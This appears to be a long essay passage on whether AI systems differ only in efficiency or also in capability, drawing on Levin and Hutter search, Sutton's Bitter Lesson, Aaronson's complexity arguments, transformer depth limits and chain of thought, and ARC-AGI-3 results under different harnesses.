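Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a faster one takes a multiple of *n* to the power 2.81. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes only a multiple of *n*² × log *n*. If one does, and a proof of its correctness and speed exists, Hutter's algorithm would come within about a factor of five of its speed on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovered the method.

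This result shows convergence. Two people could start with different correct programs for the same problem, one fast and one very slow, and on large enough inputs both would take at most about five times as long as any qualifying method.

The inputs would have to be enormous, though, because *c*ₚ roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, Hutter's formula gives about 10^309 steps, before an unspecified constant that would change the figure somewhat. A proof about a useful program would probably be much longer. Hutter himself calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous". He adds that *c*ₚ applies only to the first run of the algorithm, because later runs can resume the search through proofs where it stopped. Deutsch's constructor also has a one-time overhead, but here even the first run would take too many steps to be feasible.

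*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) notes that Hutter's bound also requires solutions to have formal proofs of correctness and time bounds that are provable and quick to calculate. If a program has no such bound, Hutter's algorithm can use the program's actual running time instead, but the guarantee then includes a factor of 5 + *d*ₚ, which is huge for the same reason as Levin's. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because Manuel Blum proved that certain problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones.

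Hutter says his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Much of what people want from AI systems is poorly specified. For example, nobody has a formal specification of a good translation or useful advice.

In *Dreams of AIXI*, Jacob Cannell applies similar reasoning to intelligence as a whole. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Cannell argues that with a near-infinite computer, a fairly simple brute-force algorithm would be optimally intelligent, and that a time-limited version is computable. According to Hutter's paper, such a version needs time on the order of *t* × 2^*l* to outperform every agent limited to time *t* and size *l*.

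A commenter on Cannell's post replied that listing all programs of length *n* takes memory exponential in *n*, and that the reachable universe allows too few operations for such a search. This seems right, and it applies to Levin's and Hutter's methods too. With infinite computing, any design that included one of these searches might do as well as any other, but we can infer very little from that about computers a billion times faster than today's.

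### General learning against hand-built design

Cannell has also proposed a more practical kind of universality. In his account, a universal learning machine has a general learning procedure that can acquire almost any skill from experience, and the brain is one example. He compares these machines with universal computers, which engineers can build in many ways. He suggests that the brain is to the simplest universal learning machine as a modern graphics chip is to a bare Turing machine.

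One critic proposed a more exact version of the comparison. Two universal computers can simulate each other, so perhaps two universal learning machines should each be able to efficiently learn to behave like the other. If so, a machine's abilities would depend mainly on its experience and computing, and much less on its design.

The same critic objected that Turing machines have a solid mathematical theory while universal learning machines are still an informal idea. Another commenter pointed out that most people, even after decades of working in accounting, can't do sums as quickly and accurately as a mechanical calculator. Cannell answered that a person has to recognise the figures before adding them, and that the brain's hardware suits approximate judgements better than exact ones. This explains the accountants' performance fairly well, but Cannell is also conceding that hardware affects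 what a learner can become good at.

Cannell, too, thinks some designs are better than others at realistic levels of computing. He favours neural networks because they reuse what they learn. Once a network can detect cats, every other skill that involves cats can use the same detector, whereas a brute-force search treats each program as entirely separate.

The best-known case for general methods is historical and comes from Richard Sutton. Patel, who has also interviewed him, introduces him as one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have worked best by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the available computing were fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a system is to build in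 what people know. But the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially, and far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical project takes.

In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks have since replaced those programs.

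Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first but that progress then levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computing grows. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

The examples are good evidence that general methods often overtake specialised ones, but weaker evidence that design stops mattering. Sutton chose cases that fit his argument, and even his vision example includes some built-in structure, since he says modern vision networks use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small filter all over an image, and people chose it because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. *A Better Lesson*, a reply Brooks posted the following week, links Sutton's essay to a stronger view popular among newcomers to the field, that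 adding massive computing to learning networks is better than designing any specialised structure. Convolution fits that view poorly because it is itself a specialised structure that people designed.

On Sutton's account, the field converges because researchers eventually abandon the methods that perform worse. Rival laboratories might then end up with similar systems, but they would do so by choosing similar methods. Sutton never claims that all designs converge. If progress with hand-built knowledge levels off while search and learning keep improving, extra computing will widen the gap between the two kinds of system.

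In a later interview published in Portuguese, IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, Sutton says that more computing helps but isn't the central ingredient of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. It also reports that he and Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab together, consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep learning from its own experience.

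Although language models are general learners that use enormous amounts of computing, they learn largely from what people have written. The 2019 essay already asked for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu, 2026) reports that Sutton repeated the lesson in a talk in July 2026. He described OaK, an architecture in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills for solving them. He admitted that nobody can build it yet, and said that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

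According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton thinks discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. He says ordinary generative AI produces variations but can't tell which are good. He credits AlphaGo with true discovery because it can judge whether a move improves its chance of winning. He says the same of Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, because code either passes its tests or fails. In his view, then, two systems with equally large amounts of computing can differ in whether they discover anything.

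### What each argument predicts

Researchers could test the simulation argument by giving a machine the complete design of a stronger one and having it reproduce the stronger machine's results on longer and longer runs. On an additively efficient computer, the extra time would stay below some fixed limit, so the ratio between the two running times would approach one. Dewey doesn't expect this from present computers, where the ratio may stay constant or grow. A growing ratio today therefore wouldn't refute him, but nobody could then use his theorem to argue that current systems are converging.

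The prediction changes if the machine has to search for the design. Levin's search can remain slower than the best program by the same enormous factor, however large the problems become. Hutter's search can get within about a factor of five of the best program's speed, but only on problems so large that 10^309 steps is a small part of the work.

Testing the learning argument requires comparing designs as their computing grows. A useful measure is the exchange rate, which is how many times more computing the weaker system needs to match the stronger one on a given task. Suppose one design needs ten times as much computing as another at a small scale. If it needs only twice as much at a large scale, the two are converging. If it still needs ten times as much, the advantage has persisted, and if it needs fifty times as much, the designs are moving apart. Sutton's account predicts that a system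 relying on hand-built knowledge will lead when computing is limited, lose its lead as computing grows, and then fall further and further behind.

Test scores alone can't show whether different designs converge as computing grows. Two systems that both get nearly full marks will have nearly the same score, even if one needs a thousand times as much computing as the other. A fair test must compare designs that don't copy each other's methods, on tasks that neither has come close to mastering.

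## The view that efficiency differences are capability differences

Deutsch treats even an enormous gap in efficiency as only a limit on speed. Other writers consider a large enough gap a difference in capability. In their view, a system that can't finish a task with any realistic amount of resources can't do it.

### Gaps too large to count as speed

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that even when we know something is computable, the time it takes to compute matters to more than engineers. Leaving the matter to engineers would be fair if the difference were between 10 seconds and 20, but complexity theorists study gaps more like the one between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. A person can write the number in a quarter of an hour. A machine that counted a billion numbers a second would need at least 10^990 seconds to reach it.

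His most striking example is mathematical proof. A computer can look for a proof that is 1,000 bits long by trying every string of that length, although the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Every laptop with enough memory can therefore, in the repertoire sense, already find any proof of reasonable length, but nobody thinks laptops have replaced mathematicians. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that could find proofs of *n* symbols in a number of steps proportional to *n* or *n* squared. Gödel thought such a machine could completely take over the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions. The laptop could eventually find every proof that this machine could, so the two would differ only in efficiency.

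Aaronson thinks the ordinary idea of knowledge already includes a time limit. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information. He suggests that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a method for answering a range of related questions in a reasonable time.

Some polynomial methods are hopelessly slow, but Aaronson argues that such cases have turned out to be rare. He also thinks the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is more useful than that between finite and infinite, which ignores differences we care about, such as that between finding a solution and checking it. Saying that two machines can compute the same things also ignores such differences.

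### A conversation by lookup table

Aaronson shows how little it means to call a task computable by describing a machine that converses by looking up every reply. People usually decide that someone is conscious after a short exchange, so he sets a very generous limit of 10^20 bits on any conversation that matters. The machine's table lists every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply that a particular person would give next. Philosophers usually associate this kind of machine with Ned Block, one of several people Aaronson cites as having made the point before him.

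The table is finite, so a computer could in principle store it and use it to pass Turing's test. Aaronson concludes that nobody can use computability theory to show that machines will fail the test. He is replying to the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians do something no computer can.

With 26 letters and a space, the table must cover 27^*n* possible conversations of *n* characters. At 86 characters, about one line of print, that number already exceeds the upper limit of roughly 10^122 bits that Aaronson cites for any observable process in the universe.

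Most of those strings are gibberish, but even without them the table soon becomes too large to store. Suppose the judge chooses each remark from only 1,000 sensible ones. A table with one entry for every sequence of 41 remarks would have 10^123 entries. A program on a one-terabyte drive takes up at most about 8 × 10^12 bits, so if it replies as well as the table would, it can't be storing every answer.

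This view bears on the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of them. Critics replied that Searle was encouraging readers to picture something as simple as a lookup table, which would be too big to fit in the universe. They argued that to explain how a compact, efficient program could give the same answers, we have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons.

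According to the critics, two programs with identical outputs could differ in whether they have a mind purely because one is exponentially larger. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. He insists only on the practical point that anyone who says machines can't pass the test must say something about resources. For example, an opponent of AI could conjecture that every program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. In 2011, Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this conjecture and little hope of proving it. Chatbots now hold long typed conversations on ordinary data-centre hardware, which makes it look considerably less plausible.

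### More time, more problems

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It shows that raising a time limit by enough lets programs solve problems that no program could solve within the old limit. On a standard Turing machine, for instance, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in *n*³ steps but no program can solve in *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input.

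The proof uses a program D whose input is the text of another program, P. D simulates P running on P's own text, then outputs the opposite answer. D has *n*³ steps, which is enough to simulate *n*² steps of P, including the overhead, if the text is long enough, and anyone can lengthen a program's text by adding blank lines. Suppose some program Q could solve D's problem in *n*² steps. Given Q's text, D has enough steps to finish simulating Q and output the opposite answer. Q is therefore wrong about its own text, so no such Q exists.

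The theorem has little bearing on a machine that is merely a thousand times faster, because it concerns how running time grows with input length and ignores constant factors. The problems used in its proof are also artificial. Thousands of more useful problems, including Sudoku on large grids, have solutions that are easy to check. Nobody has proved that these problems need more than polynomial time, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume they do.

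### The cost of different materials

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly applies the point about computing resources to brains. He accepts that all computation is equivalent given unlimited time and memory, but points out that no real computer has either, and that the time an answer takes can be a matter of life and death. He infers that two systems built on very different materials won't be equivalent in real time, and that only something very like brain tissue will think very much as people do. He adds that growing such tissue would be very expensive, and that the closer it came to human brain tissue, the more sense it would make to have a child instead, which takes nine months.

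Kelly is right that the overhead of emulation matters, but he overstates what follows from it. If a machine needs a thousand times as many operations to imitate some process in the brain, but performs each one a million times faster, it still finishes a thousand times sooner. Whether emulation is practical depends on the size of the overhead, which Kelly doesn't estimate.

Kelly himself gives the obvious reply, that AI does not need to imitate human thinking. Birds inspired the first attempts at artificial flight, but engineers succeeded with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has. He expects machine minds to be similarly alien and considers this their main asset. Inefficiency may limit how closely a machine can copy a person, but his argument does not show that a machine can't do the person's job.

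The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, gives a more careful version. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it could feasibly run on a fundamentally different material and still account for everything the system is known to do. She thinks today's digital computers qualify, since engineers could probably rebuild them from other chemical components with some loss of efficiency. The alternative has to be feasible in practice and not only possible in principle, which rules out Charles Babbage's mechanical computers, because nobody could build one big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

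Chirimuuta argues that this kind of independence is inherently wasteful. She gives the example of a person signalling with one arm. A digital code uses only two arm positions, so each signal carries one bit. If the observer can tell 16 angles apart, each signal can carry four bits, but the observer will make more mistakes and the code won't work for objects that can't move like an arm. In general, using more of a material's particular properties gets more information out of it but makes the code harder to transfer to anything else.

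Brains evolved under pressure to save energy, so Chirimuuta expects them to exploit their materials heavily. Most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions, which need little energy. Electrical pulses need more, and they carry messages that have to travel far or arrive at precise times. If the chemical details made no difference to thinking, the brain would be wasting capacity, and she believes such a wasteful brain could not have evolved. She quotes figures of about 17 watts for a human brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, nearly 120,000 times as much. She therefore doesn't expect human-like AGI without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of inorganic computing.

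The general claim about efficiency seems sound, but the claim about brains is less secure. Evolution could have made the brain efficient without giving every molecular detail a role in cognition, and some details may only keep the cells alive. Chirimuuta herself cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one, and she calls it an open question how much detail matters. Her standard is also very demanding, because the substitute must reproduce all of the brain's known cognitive abilities. A machine could fail to meet it and still outperform people at most paid work. The machine would use more energy, but this matters much less when a power station is available than when the budget is 17 watts.

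### Whether quality is only speed

The same question came up in 2014 in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant asked whether Bostrom's "quality" superintelligence differs from a speed superintelligence, since people can carry out any computation given enough time.

One reply argued that steady gains in a system's speed steadily reduce the time it needs for each task, while steady gains in its quality may suddenly reduce the time it needs for certain tasks. The example was the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A program that runs 10 per cent faster handles every such problem 10 per cent faster, but a better method of approximation may suddenly and sharply reduce the time needed to get within 15 per cent of the best possible division.

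A network of 100 points has about 6 × 10^29 possible divisions. A computer that checks a billion a second would need around 20 trillion years to try them all, and one 10 per cent faster would need about 18 trillion. If the new method takes *n*³ steps, the original computer would finish in a thousandth of a second.

Another participant doubted that speed and quality are so easy to separate. Replacing a search that takes *n* squared steps with one that takes *n* log *n* is an improvement in speed, but someone who can search possible designs ten times faster may seem to have better ideas. Conversely, a better-designed clinical trial looks like an improvement in quality, but the old design can be just as reliable with more trials.

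Working memory may be an example of this. A third participant suggested that if the brain has to try the items it is holding in every possible order, the work grows as *n* factorial (1 × 2 × ... × *n*). Five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880, so a mind that held nine would do about 3,000 times as much work as one that held five. Nobody in the discussion tested this guess, but if it is right, a mind that seems deeper is doing far more computing per thought.

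Part of the distinction still holds. Aaronson considers the task of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no two sharing a hole. A person sees at once that this is impossible. Standard programs for solving logical puzzles try one arrangement after another, and researchers have proved that large classes of such methods need exponential time. Making these programs a thousand times faster would barely help, while a program that counted the pigeons would finish immediately.

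The person and the puzzle-solver can both run the counting program, but only the person thinks of using it. Someone in the reading group said that a monkey given an unimaginably fast universal computer would know it wanted bananas but not how to use the machine to get them. Quality may reduce to speed once the right program is running, but that doesn't explain how anyone found the program. A blind search for it has the enormous overhead of Levin's method.

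### A thousand times faster

Speed alone makes a large difference to capability. At the thousandfold speed-up that Hall expected, a mind would do a year of thinking in 8 hours and 46 minutes, a four-year degree in about 35 hours, and a 40-year career in just over two weeks. An ordinary person with enough time could have each of the same thoughts, but a firm that employed such a mind could get a thousand years of work from it in one year.

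The rest of the world would not speed up. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a member of the reading group wanted to imagine people thinking and moving ten times faster, and found it easier to keep people as they are and slow physics down by a factor of ten. Crops would then seem to take ten times as long to grow, this person concluded, and cars would seem to travel along the motorway at 10 km/h. Email would hardly change, and services, which make up most of the economy, would suffer much less than farming and manufacturing. For Hall's machine, a two-week laboratory experiment would feel like 38 years.

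This sharply limits how much faster thinking helps in some kinds of work. If a project's time is split equally between thinking and waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 99 per cent of the time, the project goes about 91 times faster. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. He points out that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the data needed to settle the question don't exist yet. Mathematics and much programming involve far less waiting, so thinking a thousand times faster would speed up that work by nearly as much.

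### Constant factors and small advantages

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks people misuse both computability and complexity when they argue about AI. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he considers the argument that people must be able to think anything an AI can, because both are universal. He replies that an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

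He mainly argues against an opposing view. The technologist Ramez Naam and others hold that most interesting problems get steeply harder as they get larger, so even a much better AI could solve only slightly larger ones and would gain little from doing so. In one of Naam's examples, designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N* squared. Naam calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

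This figure seems to be based on a mistake. The square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of 2, but using it assumes that the original team could only build something as intelligent as itself. In the example, the team has just built something twice as intelligent. With twice the team's ability, the AI should reach about 2.8, its successors should reach 3.4 and then 3.7, and the series levels off at 4. Naam is still right that his assumption rules out runaway growth, at least if each generation gets the same time and hardware. But the final AI is four times as intelligent as the people who started the process, which is a substantial difference even if it is unclear exactly what "four times as intelligent" means.

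Branwen also questions how hard the problems are. Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by how hard it is to solve exactly in the worst case, but people often need to solve only easier cases or find approximate answers. Deutsch uses the travelling salesman problem as his example of a task that can outlast the universe, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length.

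Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. Branwen says careful programming and specialised hardware can make a program several orders of magnitude faster without changing how its running time grows. Two agents may face the same exponential growth in running time and still perform very differently. He quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity, since they would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours.

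Complexity theory offers an objection here. The value of a constant-factor speedup depends on how steeply a problem's running time grows with its size. Suppose an ordinary machine can just manage a problem of size 100 in the time available, and a rival is 1,000 times faster. The rival can manage size 100,000 if the running time grows in proportion to size, but only about size 110 if the running time doubles with each unit of size.

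| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest size for the ordinary machine | Largest size for the faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 100 | 100,000 |
| *n*² | 100 | about 3,160 |
| *n*³ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2^*n* | 100 | about 110 |

If the work grows as 2^*n* and the answer must be exact, a machine that is a thousand times faster can only increase the input size from 100 to 110 in the same time. Branwen's reply about doubling or multiplying the size of the input therefore holds for the first three rows but not the last.

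He also answers that small differences on single tasks can have large consequences. Gains can compound, and developers can make many copies of a successful agent. For example, a player with a 52 per cent chance of winning each point wins a match of 101 points about 66 per cent of the time and a match of 1,001 points about 90 per cent of the time. If the winner of a long match takes the whole prize, the slightly better player will usually get all of it, but if each point pays a dollar, that player earns only about 8 per cent more than the opponent.

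## The view that AI systems differ in more than efficiency

A clerk working through a chess program by hand would eventually reach the program's move, given enough time and paper. But some differences between AI systems would remain even with unlimited time and memory. A language model may stop after a fixed amount of work, so extra time doesn't help it. A computer that could run any program may not have the one a task needs. And a system may need more examples than anyone can give it, however fast it computes. People who think AI systems differ only in efficiency have a reply in each case, and some of the replies are good.

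### How much a transformer does before it answers

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the network uses an operation called attention to collect information for each token from earlier tokens, then combines it with that token's own list. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to choose the next token.

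The number of layers is the same for every input. A network with 100 layers goes through 100 rounds of collecting and combining before it produces a token, whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand. A longer prompt adds computation to each round but doesn't add rounds, because each layer processes all the positions in parallel.

Suppose somebody lines up five cups, swaps two of them at a time, and asks for the final order. A person watching would update the order after each swap, so 1,000 swaps would take 1,000 sequential updates. A network could instead combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the network has a fixed number of layers.

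*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves that such networks can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a machine with enough processors can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. Transformers are limited to this class because engineers designed them to run on many processors at once. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any other design that people can train at massive scale to have similar limits.

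The proof assumes that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Its consequences also depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. If those conjectures are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups through every list of swaps when it has to answer immediately, whatever its parameters.

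This limit may not matter much in practice. If combining pairs took four layers each time, an ideal 100-layer network could handle 2^25 swaps, or about 33 million. The limit is more serious for tasks without a known shortcut of this kind, such as simulating an arbitrary program for many steps.

A transformer that has to answer at once isn't a universal computer, because it stops computing when it reaches its last layer. A faster chip would only make it give the same answer sooner.

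### What written steps add

One reply is that transformers don't have to be run this way, because language models can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the network writes becomes part of its next input. In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each update depends only on the last written order and the next swap.

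How much this helps depends on how many steps the network may write, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show. Here *n* is the length of the input:

| Written steps allowed | Scale for *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | 10 | Slightly more at best, with no known example |
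| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

The results in the last two rows rest on a proof that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. The difficult part is determining what is on the square the machine is now reading, which requires finding the last time the machine wrote there. Attention produces averages, so after *i* steps the network may have a square's number, *x*, only as *x*/*i*, together with 1/*i*. Square 3 is then represented as 3/10 at step 10 but as 3/40 at step 40.

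Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length. They apply it to the list (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*). Rescaling removes the *i*, so square 3 gives the same list at every step, and no other square gives that list. The network can then find the earlier step by looking for a matching list.

This construction relies on three idealised assumptions: attention spreads its weight evenly over certain positions and gives none to the others, it excludes the current position, and each layer can rescale just part of its list. The limits in the table hold even without these assumptions.

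The result is good evidence that written steps remove the main obstacle, but a model may need a great many of them. Merrill and Sabharwal consider the problem of whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way links. A number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length is enough to solve it. Leaving constant factors aside, a map of 10,000 tokens could need 100 million written steps, which would take more than 11 days at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably intractable in practice.

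The proof also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can produce step-by-step reasoning that extends to longer problems. Other recent papers examine whether the steps have to be written out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) considers doing the extra steps inside the network instead, for instance by running the same layers repeatedly. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) studies when a transformer can succeed without its chain of thought.

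### What the proofs of universality assume

A truly universal computer must be able to run for any length of time, so proofs that language models are universal must let something grow without limit. In 2021, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved the result for a transformer in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. They assumed that the output could be any length, that the numbers inside the network could be arbitrarily precise, and that the network encoded each token's position in a non-standard way.

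In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans avoided the need for unlimited precision by giving an existing language model external memory. The model reads from and writes to this memory, which can grow as large as the computation requires. The model's parameters stay the same.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans et al., 2024) shows that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without a separate memory. The model reads the start of a long string of symbols through a small window, adds new symbols to the end, and moves the window along. The string is both output and memory, and it must be able to grow without limit. Schuurmans and colleagues show that 2,027 rules for adding symbols are enough for the simulation. They then wrote a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply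 every rule correctly. They always took the model's most likely output so that it would apply each rule the same way every time.

This proof is neat, but it gives little evidence of what Gemini is good at. A printed table of the 2,027 rules could replace the model and work equally well. The universality comes from the endless string and from repeating the procedure.

Garrison (2024) generalizes this in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, arguing that any system is universal if it can keep updating a current state and can look up every earlier state without error. For example, a unit that only checks whether a number is above zero can do almost nothing alone, but it becomes a counter once it can store its previous result. Garrison's proof is rather informal, though its conclusion fits the other results. However, no working AI system has a perfect record of unlimited length. Today's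 models have a context window, which limits how much text they can take in at once.

Defenders of the efficiency view can say that a language model with enough external storage is as universal as any other real machine, since laptops and human brains don't have unlimited memory either. That seems right, but people rarely use models with unlimited storage, and how they handle a model's limited memory can make a great difference.

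### One model, two harnesses

A test called ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clear example. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Software called a harness connects the model to the game. It sends the model each new screen, carries out the model's moves, and determines which information from earlier turns the model can still use.

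ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on 3 September 2026. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and condenses a long history into a summary. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at best with the first and 99.9 per cent with the second. Its results at four settings for how much reasoning it does, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars, were:

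| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Spending more did not make up for the missing context. The most expensive run with the Standard harness scored 35.2 per cent, while every run with the other harness cost less than half as much and scored at least 96.7 per cent.

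OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same pattern.

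The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's answer that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7 per cent, about eight times Sol's score under the same memory arrangement. Memory clearly matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models.

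These results do not prove that Astra lacks universality with the Standard harness, since with enough notes it could perhaps record everything it needed. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so part of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 reflects how efficiently Astra uses game actions. The results do show that what Astra can do depends on the harness. OpenAI has since replaced the model, launching its successor on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

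### Having the right program

In the example from the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a monkey has a universal computer but can't program it to get bananas. The participant who proposed the example thought he would do better than the monkey, but not enormously better. *Superintelligence 5* records that he could think of some uses for such a machine but doubted it would easily give him a really good strategy for changing the world, because he would still have to decide which algorithms to run. Another participant distinguished an agent that can do any intellectual task by following the right procedure from one that can work out which procedure to follow. Most people could carry out a Turing machine's steps if someone explained how, but this gives them only the first ability.

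Loading a program can also be harder for some machines than for others. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that a system can't follow an algorithm unless it has a suitable architecture, meaning components arranged so that they can process the right kind of representation. A digital computer has a processor and memory arranged to run stored programs, but Piccinini thinks the evidence shows that brains mostly compute in non-digital ways. If so, a grandmaster's brain can't load a chess program the way a laptop can. The grandmaster could follow the program only with pencil and paper, at the clerk's speed.

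In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt illustrates the problem of finding a program by imagining a Library of Turing. The mathematician Olle Häggström introduces the idea in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015) with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible book of 1,312,000 characters, including *Hamlet*, though almost all of them are gibberish. Häggström observes that anyone with a word processor already has access to this library. Typing the first letter selects a building, the second selects a floor, and so on to the last character, so finding a good book there is the same task as writing one.

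Husfeldt's library contains every computer program up to 10^20 characters long. The number of programs in it has about 2 × 10^20 digits. He accepts that one of these programs is far more intelligent than any person, because he doubts that the human brain is the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. But he calls it a fallacy to conclude that computers will eventually find this program by searching. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and even Levin's search, which favours short programs, is infeasible for programs of 1,000 bits.

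Häggström replies that the library has structure. Without it, no method would beat blind search, and nobody could write useful software. Evolution found the human brain by small improvements, and programmers can also take large, deliberate steps. Husfeldt grants that a path of such steps exists but says nobody knows how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. He thought machine learning was an unlikely route.

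That last judgement now looks wrong. Training a neural network means changing its parameters a little at a time in whatever direction reduces its errors, which is one way of following a path of small improvements. This kind of search produced GPT-6 Astra. Husfeldt's argument against blind search still holds, but it doesn't show how good the available guided searches are, which is the main question.

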